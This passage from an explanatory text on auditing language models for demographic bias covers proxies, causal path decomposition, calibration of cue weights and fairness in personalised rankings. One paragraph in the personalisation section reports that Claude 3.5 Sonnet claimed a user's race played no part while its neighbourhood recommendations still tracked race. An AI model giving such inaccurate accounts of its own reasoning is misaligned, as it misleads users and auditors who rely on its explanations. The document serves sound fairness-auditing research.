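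The average answers differed little between groups. Where a salary difference was significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by an average of $360 and never by more than $571. But recommendations after individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. A conversation's topic generally predicted the answer better than the user's attributes or features of the text such as emotion and readability. Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for a job.

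The researchers then compared pairs of users who did or did not share a group and a topic. These are the average differences between two users' salary recommendations from Gemma 3 12B:

| | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group** | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| **Different group** | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users who shared a topic and a group differed by $1,494. Having different topics added about $180 to that difference, and being in different groups added at most $14, so most of the variation came from something else. The 22 topic categories in this set of conversations were broad, which may hide part of the effect of topic.

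A topic is a proxy only if some groups discuss it more than others. In conversations where users chose their own subjects, younger people talked more about looking for a job, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity. In the other collection, most conversations began with one of 560 prepared messages, assigned at random. These conversations are better evidence that the topic itself changes the answer, because random assignment separates the topic from the kind of person who would normally raise it, but they can't show which groups prefer which topics.

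Topics explain only part of the small differences between groups. Adding them to the statistical model reduced the influence of the users' attributes by about 14%. The study's title therefore somewhat overstates the finding, but topics are still worth testing because, in a system with a long memory, they could affect unrelated advice.

### Splitting a bundle of cues

Real applications contain several cues. An auditor can measure their combined effect by changing them all together, then use a two-by-two design to find out where it comes from. Keita and colleagues did this for the male and female résumés whose salary estimates they compared.

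In one example, the female version of the résumé describes "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version describes "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models assessed 2,484 résumés, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

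To split this gap between the name line and the descriptive words, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and added two crossed versions, one with the male name line and the female-coded words and one with the reverse. Let S_mf be the estimated salary with a male name line and female-coded words, and label the other three versions in the same way. The effect of the name line is the average difference it makes with the words held fixed:

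N = ½[(S_mm − S_fm) + (S_mf − S_ff)]

The effect of the words is the average difference they make with the name line held fixed:

W = ½[(S_mm − S_mf) + (S_fm − S_ff)]

The two effects add up exactly to the original gap, S_mm − S_ff. Four of the models were still available for this experiment. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions, and "n.s." marks those that were not significant.

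| Model and role | Male name line | Male-coded words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, recruiter | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini, senior | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| DeepSeek, senior | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Llama, senior | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
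| Mistral, senior | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the male name line did so significantly in only four. In those four, the name line accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap, but this range overstates the typical share because it excludes the cases where the name line made little difference. Averaged over all eight, the name line contributed about 0.8 of 2.6 percentage points, or 30%.

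The split also depends on the type of output. When the models wrote a short recommendation for each candidate, the name line had a significant effect on the use of warm or assertive adjectives in only one of 16 tests. The descriptive words had much more influence, partly because the models repeated them.

This experiment doesn't separate direct from proxy-mediated bias. The name line contains a first name, which is a proxy, but "Mrs." and "she/her" state the applicant's gender. To separate them, an auditor would need to vary the name independently of the title and pronouns. The descriptive words are proxies, but some of the male phrases, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", also suggest more senior experience. The experiment measures how much those words change the output, but not whether that change is justified.

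### When cues for the same group disagree

An auditor could test whichever proxy for a group was easiest if they all had the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues checked whether they do in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on health, salaries and the law, where the user's race was irrelevant to the right answer. They used a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or a stated label to indicate that the user was Black or White.

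Researchers measured how far each cue shifted the model's answer to each question from the answer it gave without the cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. Three lists of Black names with few names in common gave almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.99, so the choice between well-made lists mattered little. Names and labels correlated at 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49.

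The type of cue affected the pattern of outputs more than the group did. Outputs correlated at 0.98 between Black and White cues of the same type, but at 0.66 between different types of cues for the same race. A high correlation doesn't rule out bias, because it would still be perfect if a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user.

The researchers therefore also compared average answers for each of the nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of them, at least two cues led to clearly opposite results about which race received the better outcome. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine. A single cue pointed in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These are rates of disagreement rather than error, because the majority could be wrong.

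Part of the explanation is that some cues are much easier to recognise. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Cues also differ in ways unrelated to race, such as how easy the text is to read. Readability helped predict the answers in all nine combinations, and the race the model inferred helped in seven.

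A model can respond to a proxy without recognising the group it indicates. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. Neplenbroek and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a large open model, infer seven attributes from earlier conversations. Only its guesses about gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always choosing the most common group. An auditor who finds that a model can't guess someone's race therefore needs to test its output as well.

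A test of one cue supports a claim only about that cue, model and task. For example, an auditor could report that a chatbot recommended lower salaries to users with the Black names on a particular list. That would not show that the chatbot generally disadvantages Black users, since it might respond differently when the cue is African American English instead of a name. Likewise, finding no effect of names doesn't rule out an effect of dialect. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that occur in real use and reporting the result for each, along with the range across cues.

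How often a cue occurs also matters. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, so a penalty for the dialect would not affect everyone in the group. To estimate the effect on the whole group, an auditor would need to know how many of the system's users write in the dialect and how heavily they use it.

The type of cue also helps explain why studies disagree about whether stated labels or proxies have larger effects. Models recognise labels more reliably than proxies, which should make the effects of labels larger. But developers train models to be careful about stated groups, which can reduce a label's effect or turn it into a preference for the group. Tamkin and colleagues found larger effects from labels, mostly in favour of minorities, while Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect led to harsher judgements than naming African Americans did. These results are compatible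 because the labels and the dialect moved the outputs in opposite directions.

The available answers also affect the results. Models that can decline to answer, as in ImplicitBBQ, may look much less biased when the text states a label. Some of the disagreement is only about terminology, since researchers classify names differently. The pattern also has exceptions, such as German dialects and Straattaal, which produced stronger associations when the prompt named them. This may be because developers have trained models to be careful about race and religion, but not about regional or youth dialects.

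## Deciding how much of a measured effect is unfair

Paired tests can show that a screener scores women lower than men, or that it marks applicants down for a word that women use more often, but not how much of the resulting gap is unfair. Auditors can separate prejudice from relevant information in two ways. In *causal decomposition*, they divide the gap between two groups into the parts that arise through the stated attribute, through proxies and through qualifications, and must judge which of these routes are legitimate. In *comparison with evidence*, they check whether the model gives one or a few cues more weight than their predictive value supports, which requires data on what the cues predict.

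### Splitting a gap into paths

Suppose a screener scores job applications with this invented formula:

Y = 70 − 2X − 5R + 10B

An application's score is 70 − 2X − 5R + 10B. X is 1 if the application states that the applicant is a woman and 0 if it states that they are a man. R is 1 if the applicant uses the word "supportive" and 0 otherwise, and B is the result of a skills test, from 0 to 1. The word appears in 80% of women's applications and 20% of men's. Women average 0.5 on the test and men 0.6. The average application score is therefore 70 − 2 − 4 + 5 = 69 for women and 70 − 1 + 6 = 75 for men.

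The *total effect* of sex is the difference between the average score if every applicant were a woman (x₁) and the average if every applicant were a man (x₀). With E for an average, it is:

TE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)] = 69 − 75 = −6

Part of this effect travels through the word and the test result, which differ between women and men. Variables of this kind are *mediators*, and W stands for all of them together. To separate their contribution, imagine applications that state "woman" but have the wording and test results of men's applications. Their average score is 70 − 2 − 1 + 6 = 73. The *natural direct effect* is the change from switching the label alone, and the *natural indirect effect* is the further change from switching the mediators as well:

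NDE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)] = 73 − 75 = −2

NIE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] = 69 − 73 = −4

The indirect effect then divides into a part that passes through qualifications and a part that passes through proxies. Each is a *path-specific effect*, the part of an attribute's effect that passes through a chosen set of variables.

| Path | Difference, women minus men | Points per unit | Contribution to the gap |
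|---|---|---|---|
| Stated sex | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| "Supportive" (proxy) | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −5 | −3 |
| Test result (qualification) | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | +10 | −1 |
| Total | | | −6 |

The proxy's contribution to the gap is its effect on the score multiplied by the difference in how common it is among men and women. If men used the word as often as women, the screener would still deduct five points for it, but this would add nothing to the gap.

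If the employer deletes the stated sex from every application, the direct effect disappears and a gap of −4 remains. That figure is exact only because the formula is fixed. Without the stated sex, a language model might infer sex from the wording and give "supportive" a different weight, so an auditor has to rerun the test after the deletion.

When cues interact, the split depends on which path is counted first. Suppose each unit of test result added 10 points to most applicants' scores but only 5 to the scores of those who use the word "supportive", and suppose that within each sex the word has no connection with test results. Women's lower results would then lower their scores by 0.9 points if they used the word as rarely as men do, but by 0.6 points at their actual rate. Neither figure is more correct. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, average the two figures, here giving 0.75,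 and treat the proxy path the same way, so that the two paths always add up to the indirect effect. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) prove in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another within each group.

Auditors don't know a real screener's formula, so they have to estimate these averages. To estimate the average for the imagined applications that combine "woman" with men's mediators, they can take women's average score for each combination of wording and test result, weight it by how common that combination is among men, and add up the results. This requires enough women with the combinations typical of men.

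A gap between real groups can also include a part that sex did not cause. If the women in a pool happen to be younger than the men, and younger people score lower, some of the gap comes from age. Age is then a *confounder*, and its part of the gap is a *spurious effect*. The analyst has to decide which variables are confounders and which are mediators, and this decision can reverse the conclusion.

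Berarducci and colleagues provide an unintended example in their study of why more women than men have low incomes in the Adult census records. When they treated education as a confounder and weekly hours as a mediator, the direct effect of sex accounted for about 16 percentage points of the 19-point gap. In another analysis, they treated household relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The total effect of sex fell to half a point, and household relationship accounted for nearly all of a 17-point gap. They concluded that they had found no substantial discrimination in this second analysis.

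That conclusion is hard to accept. A confounder must not be an effect of the attribute, but the relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", so the analysis could hardly compare women and men with the same value in that column. Treating this near-direct cue to sex as a confounder was enough to remove most of the measured effect of sex.

### Five patterns in résumé scores

Most résumé audits give both versions of an applicant the same qualifications, so they can't measure effects that pass through qualifications. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés that follow US population statistics. They drew profiles of working nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44 from a census survey, and based years of experience on a long-running household survey. They drew first names from official records for each sex and birth year,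 and surnames from census figures for each race. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, so the men's and women's résumés differ in education and experience roughly as the surveys suggest.

The researchers assigned education and years of experience to a "business necessity" path, and name and state of residence to a "redlining" path. Four language models scored the résumés as text, from 0 to 100. Four models that accept images scored them as pictures, with and without a photo of the applicant. The five occupations, three formats, two attributes (gender and race) and four models per format gave 120 tests. In 80 of them, the résumé had no photo and did not state the attribute.

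| Pattern | Tests |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé omits the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out, leaving no significant total | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

A test can fit more than one pattern, and GPT-4o mini's scores for software developers fit three. On average, men scored only 0.03 points lower than women. They gained 1.63 points through qualifications but lost 0.78 through proxies and 0.88 through the estimated direct effect.

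These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but a small difference can decide who makes a shortlist. The counts also depend on statistical significance, because Yu and colleagues treat an effect as negligible if its 95% confidence interval includes zero. A test in the "qualifications only" row may therefore have a direct effect that was too small to detect. They also did not correct for the number of tests, so if there were no direct effects, about four of the 80 tests would still appear to show one. Chance alone can't explain the 49 that did, but it could account for some of the patterns found in only six tests.

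### A direct effect when the text omits the attribute

Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 direct effects as evidence that models infer gender or race from names, education and other details, and then use that inference. But a model that infers gender from a name is responding to the name, which is part of the proxy path. Two résumés with identical text receive the same score, apart from random variation, whether a man or a woman submits them, so the direct effect would have to be zero if the analysis held the whole text fixed.

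The estimates can differ from zero because the analysis does not hold the whole text fixed. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers sorted first names into male, female and neutral, counting a name as male or female only if more than 75% of the people with that name are of that sex. A 70% female name and a 70% male name are therefore both neutral. If a model scores the two differently, the proxy path does not capture part of the difference, and the analysis can record that part as direct. The researchers also merged the states into four regions and seven levels of education into three. High-school graduates and people with some college share a category, so part of a "direct" effect could be a response to qualifications.

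Direct and proxy effects are also hard to separate because first names reveal gender so well that few men have typically female names. With so little data to distinguish the effect of gender from the effect of the name, an error that raises one estimate tends to lower the other. In 13 of the 20 gender tests on text résumés, the direct and proxy estimates have opposite signs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored accountants, for example, men appeared to gain 5.3 points directly and lose 6.2 through proxies. The model seems unlikely to strongly favour men while strongly penalising men's names. The sum of the two estimates, a loss of about one point, is probably more reliable than either one.

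A direct effect in a de-identified text is best read as the part of the gap that the recorded variables don't explain. In real résumés, this part would include the effects of hobbies, phrasing and anything else the auditor did not record. It is a reason to look for missing proxies, for example with counterfactual pairs that change only the name, but it doesn't show that the model responds to the attribute independently of the cues in the text.

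The direct effect is easier to interpret when the résumé includes a photo, because the photo shows the applicant's apparent gender and race. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was in InternVL2-8B's scores for construction labourers, where the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.1 points to 7.4. An image generator made the photos, and they may also differ in hairstyle or glasses, but a gap of that size is a good reason to remove photos before screening.

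Yu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a model with a known, planted bias. Until someone does, the individual path estimates deserve less confidence than a simple paired test of the same cue.

### When the model also invents the facts

A résumé screener scores the education and experience that an applicant provides, but a chatbot writing a story, a sample customer profile or a fictional case study can generate those details itself. It might give a woman less education than a man and then treat her exactly as it would a man with the same education. A counterfactual pair with fixed qualifications would miss this bias, because it is in the qualifications the model generated.

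Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends the decomposition to such cases by replacing real data with the model's output in stages. The study of marijuana use, for example, began with a US survey that recorded people's race, sex, age, education, income and drug use:

1. The model receives everything except drug use and supplies that.
2. The model receives race, sex and age, and supplies education, income and drug use.
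3. The model supplies all the variables.

In the middle stage, for instance, the prompt asks for a story about a White woman aged 24 that mentions her education, her income and whether she smokes marijuana every month. Another language model then extracts these facts from the story. Comparing each stage with the one before shows how the direct, indirect and spurious effects change, which gives nine possible changes. In ordinary prediction the model supplies only the outcome, so six of the nine are zero by definition. Older methods could therefore ignore those six, but an audit of generated text has to consider them too.

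After adjusting for sex, age, education and income, Black and Hispanic people in the survey were 3.8 percentage points less likely than White people to use marijuana monthly. When Gemma 3 27B supplied education, income and drug use, they were 4.3 points more likely to do so. This difference is in the opposite direction from the real one, so the model had not merely copied a real difference between groups.

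Plečko tested ten open models on marijuana use, diabetes and income. Depending on the model, 7% to 44% of the effects that disadvantage a group in the real data changed direction. Some of these reversals favoured the group. In the diabetes survey, differences in education, income, weight and exercise raised the risk for Black and Hispanic people by 2.7 points, but in data generated entirely by Qwen 3.5 27B they lowered it by 6.3 points. Such a reversal can also do harm, for example if a health service uses the generated profiles to decide which patients to screen.

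### Comparing a cue's weight with the evidence

Decomposition measures how much of a gap passes through a proxy, but it doesn't show whether the model gives that proxy too much weight. If employees who call themselves "supportive" do perform slightly worse in some job, a small deduction for using that word may be accurate and a large one excessive. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested whether models weight such cues correctly, using a simulation where they knew exactly what each cue predicted.

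The researchers showed a model two invented patients, described by numbers, and had it choose which one to treat first. Some of the numbers always predicted the patient's risk. Others were proxies, which tended to be higher in one of two groups. The prompt never mentioned the groups. The researchers could set how well the proxies predicted risk, including not at all. To measure how much the model relied on the proxies, they took one patient in each pair, the target, and replaced the proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group. They changed nothing else about either patient.

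The *proxy-specific effect* is the resulting change in how often the model chooses the target. Let Z be 1 if the model chooses the target and 0 if it doesn't. The superscript gives the group used to set the target's proxies, and the subscript shows which patient came first in the prompt:

PSE = average over pairs of ½(Z¹₁ + Z¹₂) − ½(Z⁰₁ + Z⁰₂)

If the model chose the target in 60% of cases with one group's proxy values and 40% with the other's, the effect would be 20 percentage points.

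Wu and Xiao compared this effect with two references. The *full-information reference* applies the rule that generated the patients' risk, so it reflects perfect knowledge of what the proxies predict. The *reference learner* is a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same 80 example patients that the model received in its prompt. It reflects what someone could reasonably learn from that limited evidence. The model relies on the proxies too much if its effect is larger than the reference, and too little if its effect is smaller.

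When the proxies predicted nothing, the learner's average effect was zero, but the models' effects were 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. These prompts did not say whether a high value was good or bad, so the models were not following an instruction. Claude still had an effect of about 16 points on examples built so that no proxy correlated linearly with risk.

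The researchers then made the proxies more predictive, which raised the learner's effect from zero to 23 points. If a model had adjusted as much as the learner, plotting its effect against the learner's would have given a slope of 1. The average slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so these models added about half a point for every ten points of additional reliance that the evidence supported. A repeated test of GPT-5.6 Terra gave a slope of 0.28, with a wide margin of error.

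DeepSeek's results show why the size of an effect is not enough to tell how much of it is unfair. Its effect was 24 points when the proxies were useless, and 21 points when the learner's effect was 23. An audit that measured only the change in the model's choices would have treated these cases alike, although the reliance was unjustified in the first and close to appropriate in the second.

Part of the cause was the way the prompt displayed the proxies. Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four categories, which they labeled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels contained the same information. These are the effects in percentage points:

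| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (not significant) |

The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, although nothing in the examples supported this. Credit tiers, income bands and neighbourhood deprivation scores are also ordered, and they often differ between racial groups. A model could therefore disadvantage one group by inferring too much from the order of the levels. An auditor can easily check for this by replacing the levels with arbitrary codes and rerunning the test.

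Results from a test on real hospital records were more mixed. Claude had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first, and the proxies were the type of insurance and the source of admission. Neither has a natural order, and neither affected the researchers' risk score. Replacing them changed the average choice by only 0.2 points. But when the researchers made insurance predictive and switched a patient from a private insurer to Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, the effect was 40 points, compared with a full-information reference of about 10. Claude could therefore use the insurance field, even though the average effect was small.

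An accurate model can still rely too much on a proxy. In one condition, the four models' accuracy differed by about two percentage points, while their proxy-specific effects differed by nearly 17. Claude's proxy-specific effect disappeared when the prompt gave the exact weight of every field, so at least part of the problem arises when a model has to infer how much each field matters.

An employer can use the same approach if it has records of how its staff performed. Suppose the records in the invented example support deducting two points for "supportive", not five. Of the three points that women lose through the word, 1.2 would reflect the evidence and 1.8 would be excess. Without such records, an auditor can still measure the deduction but can't determine how much of it is excessive. The simulation is also simpler than hiring, because Wu and Xiao knew every patient's true risk, and nobody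 has an equally clear measure of how good an employee someone will be.

### Who decides which paths are legitimate

In the invented example, the arithmetic is the same whether two, five or six points of the gap are judged unfair. If the job is nursing and the employer has good reason to care how applicants describe their work with patients, the word may be relevant, and only the two points from stated sex are clearly unfair. If the word is irrelevant, five points are unfair. If women did worse on the test because a previous employer had kept them out of training, someone could reasonably call all six unfair.

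Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this problem is fundamental because calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it. Causal measurement therefore cannot identify discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair. Yu and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their assignment of paths as one possible choice and say that the final judgement depends on law and context.

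*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Individual departments admitted women at about the same rate as men or slightly more often, but women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination, and separates it from the indirect effect through choice of department. On that view, the university did not discriminate. Someone else might question the indirect effect too, and ask why the departments that attracted women had so few places.

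The objection is correct, but decomposition is still useful. A single figure for "bias" depends on the same moral choice but hides it. With a separate figure for each path, an employer, court or applicant who disagrees with the auditor's choice can recalculate the unfair share. The auditor should report every path and state who decided which ones were legitimate. Ideally, that decision is made before anyone sees the results.

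### Qualifications that carry past discrimination

Employers most want to defend the path through qualifications, but sex can affect qualifications too. Yu and colleagues based their applicants' experience on real work histories, which can reflect jobs that women did not get because of their sex and years they spent caring for children. When the four language models scored software developers, men gained between 1.4 and 2.8 points through education and experience. Calling this path "business necessity" is generous, because nobody checked how much an additional year of experience improves a developer's work.

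Comparison with evidence has the same weakness when the evidence comes from people's judgements. If managers give employees described as "supportive" poor ratings out of prejudice, the word will predict poor ratings, and a model that penalises it will appear well calibrated. Sales figures or error rates may be better evidence than managers' ratings, though they can also reflect who received the best clients or the newest equipment.

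An employer can reply that it did not cause the earlier discrimination and still needs people who can do the work. This is a reasonable defence of a qualification the job requires, such as a nursing licence. It is weaker when the employer could use a fairer measure, such as a test of current skills in place of an unbroken work history. Auditors can calculate how much each qualification contributes to the gap. One that contributes a lot but predicts performance poorly is the obvious candidate for replacement.

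### Whether race or sex can be switched

The formulas for direct and indirect effects assume that sex can change while other things stay fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this a conceptual mistake. Each arrow in a causal diagram is supposed to represent a separate mechanism that can change without affecting the others, a property called *modularity*. But they argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what being a woman means in a particular society. The expectation that women will choose certain subjects may be one example. If it is, nobody can change a person's sex while keeping that expectation fixed, or remove the expectation and still be studying the same category.

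*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) describes a related problem with the claim that Nora would have received a loan if she had not been Latina. Assessing this claim requires deciding what else about Nora would have been different, such as her neighbourhood, her school or how much money she inherited. Different choices can make the claim true or false, so the paper recommends stating them explicitly. Path-specific effects have the same difficulty because they still start by toggling race between white and black at the top of a diagram, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

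A common reply is that experiments change how someone perceives a person's race, not the race itself. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced a widely used causal definition of fairness, describes randomised names on job applications this way. Another reply, according to *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, is to treat race as a cluster of characteristics and study changes in each. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge the usual view that the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment.

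The reply about perception works better for language models than for people. A screener has only the text, and an auditor can replace "female" with "male" or Anna with Peter. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the paired tests, although people can still disagree about what the word or name represents. Claims about what a particular woman's education would have been if she had been a man are much harder to defend. Even someone who accepts such claims in principle may not have a causal model that gets them right. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that commonly used causal models often can't produce the correct counterfactuals.

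Some researchers have tried to do without modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes *backtracking* counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace a change back to differences in earlier circumstances. Auditors can also take the simpler option of treating the invented example as accounting. Women's test results are 0.1 lower on average, and the screener gives ten points per unit, so this difference accounts for one point of the gap. That statement is true whether or not sex caused the difference in results. It doesn't establish what would have happened under other circumstances, but an auditor of a résumé screener rarely needs to know that.

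### Proxies that predict but remain off limits

Using a cue may be wrong even if it predicts the outcome accurately and the model gives it the right weight. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* explains that US constitutional law mostly forbids using sex as a proxy for other traits. For example, the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, may not treat being male as a sign that an applicant has the will and capacity to succeed there. But it may set different training requirements for women and men, because the law allows for what courts call "real differences". Even lawyers find the line between forbidden proxies and real differences unclear.

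There is also a moral reason for such rules. A woman who would have succeeded at the institute gains nothing from its prediction being accurate on average. Neither does an applicant whom a screener marks down because other people from the same postcode performed badly. An employer can reply that every prediction about a person, including one based on test results, relies partly on what similar people have done. But applicants can usually do more to improve a test result than to change their sex or where they grew up.

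Wu and Xiao leave this question open and measure only whether a model's reliance matches the evidence. Their method is therefore more useful for finding fault with a model than for clearing it. If a field predicts nothing but still changes who receives treatment first, accuracy can't justify using it. If the field predicts something, the auditor still has to find out whether the law or the employer's standards allow its use. The law may even require a model to rely on a field less than the evidence supports, as with sex and insurance premiums in the European Union.

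## Auditing rankings made for a user

A news site, job board or shop can use a language model to order its articles, vacancies or products for each visitor. The protected attribute then belongs to the reader, not to anyone in the list. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a model ranked three news stories for users named Jack and Sophie. Jack's list began with a story about an American football player hit with his own helmet, followed by one about Taylor Swift's dispute over royalties. Sophie's list reversed these two, and both lists ended with a golf story.

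A lower salary estimate is worse than a higher one, but a different list of news stories may not be worse. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable before measuring them.

### When personalisation is wanted

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compares two students who ask a chatbot which universities to consider. One says they are Black, which suggests they want the answer to take this into account. The other mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, but has not asked for recommendations based on race and may not be Black. If the chatbot suggests historically Black colleges to both, it is personalising its answer for the first student but stereotyping the second.

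The researchers sent seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for universities or neighbourhoods, and calculated the average share of people in the recommended places who were of the user's race. Stating a race raised this share most, except for White users. Mentioning organisations or hobbies associated with a race raised it less, but consistently, and dialect had little effect. The models' explanations were unreliable here too. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that a user's race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who gave no hint of their race.

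Ignoring identity isn't neutral either, since requests without any hint of race produced recommendations much like those for White users. A rule that everyone must receive the same list could therefore give everyone the list that suits the majority. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) ask in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* whether recommending Italian films to an Italian speaker is bias or personalisation. Most people would probably welcome the film recommendations, but might object if a job board showed women fewer engineering vacancies.

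How to judge a difference between rankings depends on the stakes, what other information the model has about the user, and what the prompt requested. If the model has a user's browsing history, it has direct evidence of that person's taste, so their sex should rarely change the list much. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o recommend ten products for a named race or gender group and explain why its members would need them. Because this prompt called for products specific to each group, differences between the lists are weak evidence of how the model would treat a customer who only mentioned their sex.

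### Explicit and implicit ranking unfairness

Xu and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a user's list must not depend on a sensitive attribute at all. Let L_K(u) be the list of K items for user u, and let s and s′ be two values of the attribute, such as male and female. The ranking is fair if:

P(L_K(u) | s_u = s) = P(L_K(u) | s_u = s′)

P is the probability of each possible list, which allows for random variation between runs. The researchers then distinguish two ways to break the rule:

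- *Explicit ranking unfairness:* L_K(u) = f(p_u, v_u, s_u) and the equation fails. The model f receives the prompt p_u, other details v_u and the stated attribute s_u.
- *Implicit ranking unfairness:* L_K(u) = f(p_u, v_u) and the equation still fails. The model never receives the stated attribute, but the lists differ between groups because details such as names are correlated with it.

The first corresponds to direct bias and the second to proxy use. Both definitions count every difference as unfair, including personalisation that the user wants. (They also treat names as "non-sensitive" details, which other researchers dispute.)

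The researchers told the model that it was a recommender system, gave it a user's browsing history and asked it to rank a set of candidates for that user. Before the word "user", they inserted a label, such as "male", or a name, such as Jack, Emily, Deshawn or Wei. They took popular first names from 229 countries and regions, including 1,068 male and 1,040 female names. In another test, they used email addresses from leading universities on each continent.

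The histories came from two collections. MIND contains the clicks of a million users on Microsoft's news service, and the other contains applications for about 366,000 vacancies on the job site CareerBuilder in 2012. Each trial used 300 records. Neither collection includes the users' sex or race, so the researchers assigned the labels and names themselves. This isolates the effect of the cue, but it can't measure how well the system serves real women and men, whose histories may differ.

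### NDCG and the U-metric

To score a list, Xu and colleagues compared it with what the user had actually chosen. *NDCG*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, is a measure of ranking accuracy that gives more credit for a chosen item near the top:

DCG@K = Σ r_k / log₂(k + 1), for k = 1 to K

NDCG@K = DCG@K / (the highest DCG@K possible for that user)

Here r_k is 1 if the user chose the item in position k and 0 otherwise. If the user chose only one item, the list scores 1 when that item comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it is not in the top K.

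The *U-metric* measures how far the groups' average scores are from one another:

U = (1/|S|) Σ |M(s) − M̄|

M(s) is the average NDCG for group s, M̄ is the mean of the group averages, and |S| is the number of groups. If the average NDCG is 0.62 for one group and 0.58 for the other, the mean is 0.60 and each group is 0.02 away from it, so U = 0.02. With two groups, U is half the difference between their averages.

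Xu and colleagues report a U of 0.80 for job rankings and the five continents, although an average over five groups can't exceed 0.48. Published values of U from different tables may therefore not be on the same scale.

### What the names changed

For gender and race, U was about two to four times as high with names as with stated labels. For continent, U was similar with both. The models were several versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are long out of date, so the ratio is not an estimate for current systems.

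It also seems to conflict with Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that stated race had the largest effect. But they measured the racial make-up of the recommended places, whereas U measures differences in accuracy. In their study, users also asked the chatbot to keep their race in mind, while the labels in Xu and colleagues' prompt only described the user.

Names also changed the topics. Male names produced more news about politics, and female names more about health, art, sport and daily life. In the job rankings, male names led to more service work and female names to more medical work, while Black names led to more service work and fewer teaching posts. The topic measure was rough because it compared each item's vector with a list of keywords, and the list for politics included "hurricane". When the researchers removed the browsing histories and kept only the names, the differences between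 men's and women's news topics followed almost the same pattern (correlation 0.97).

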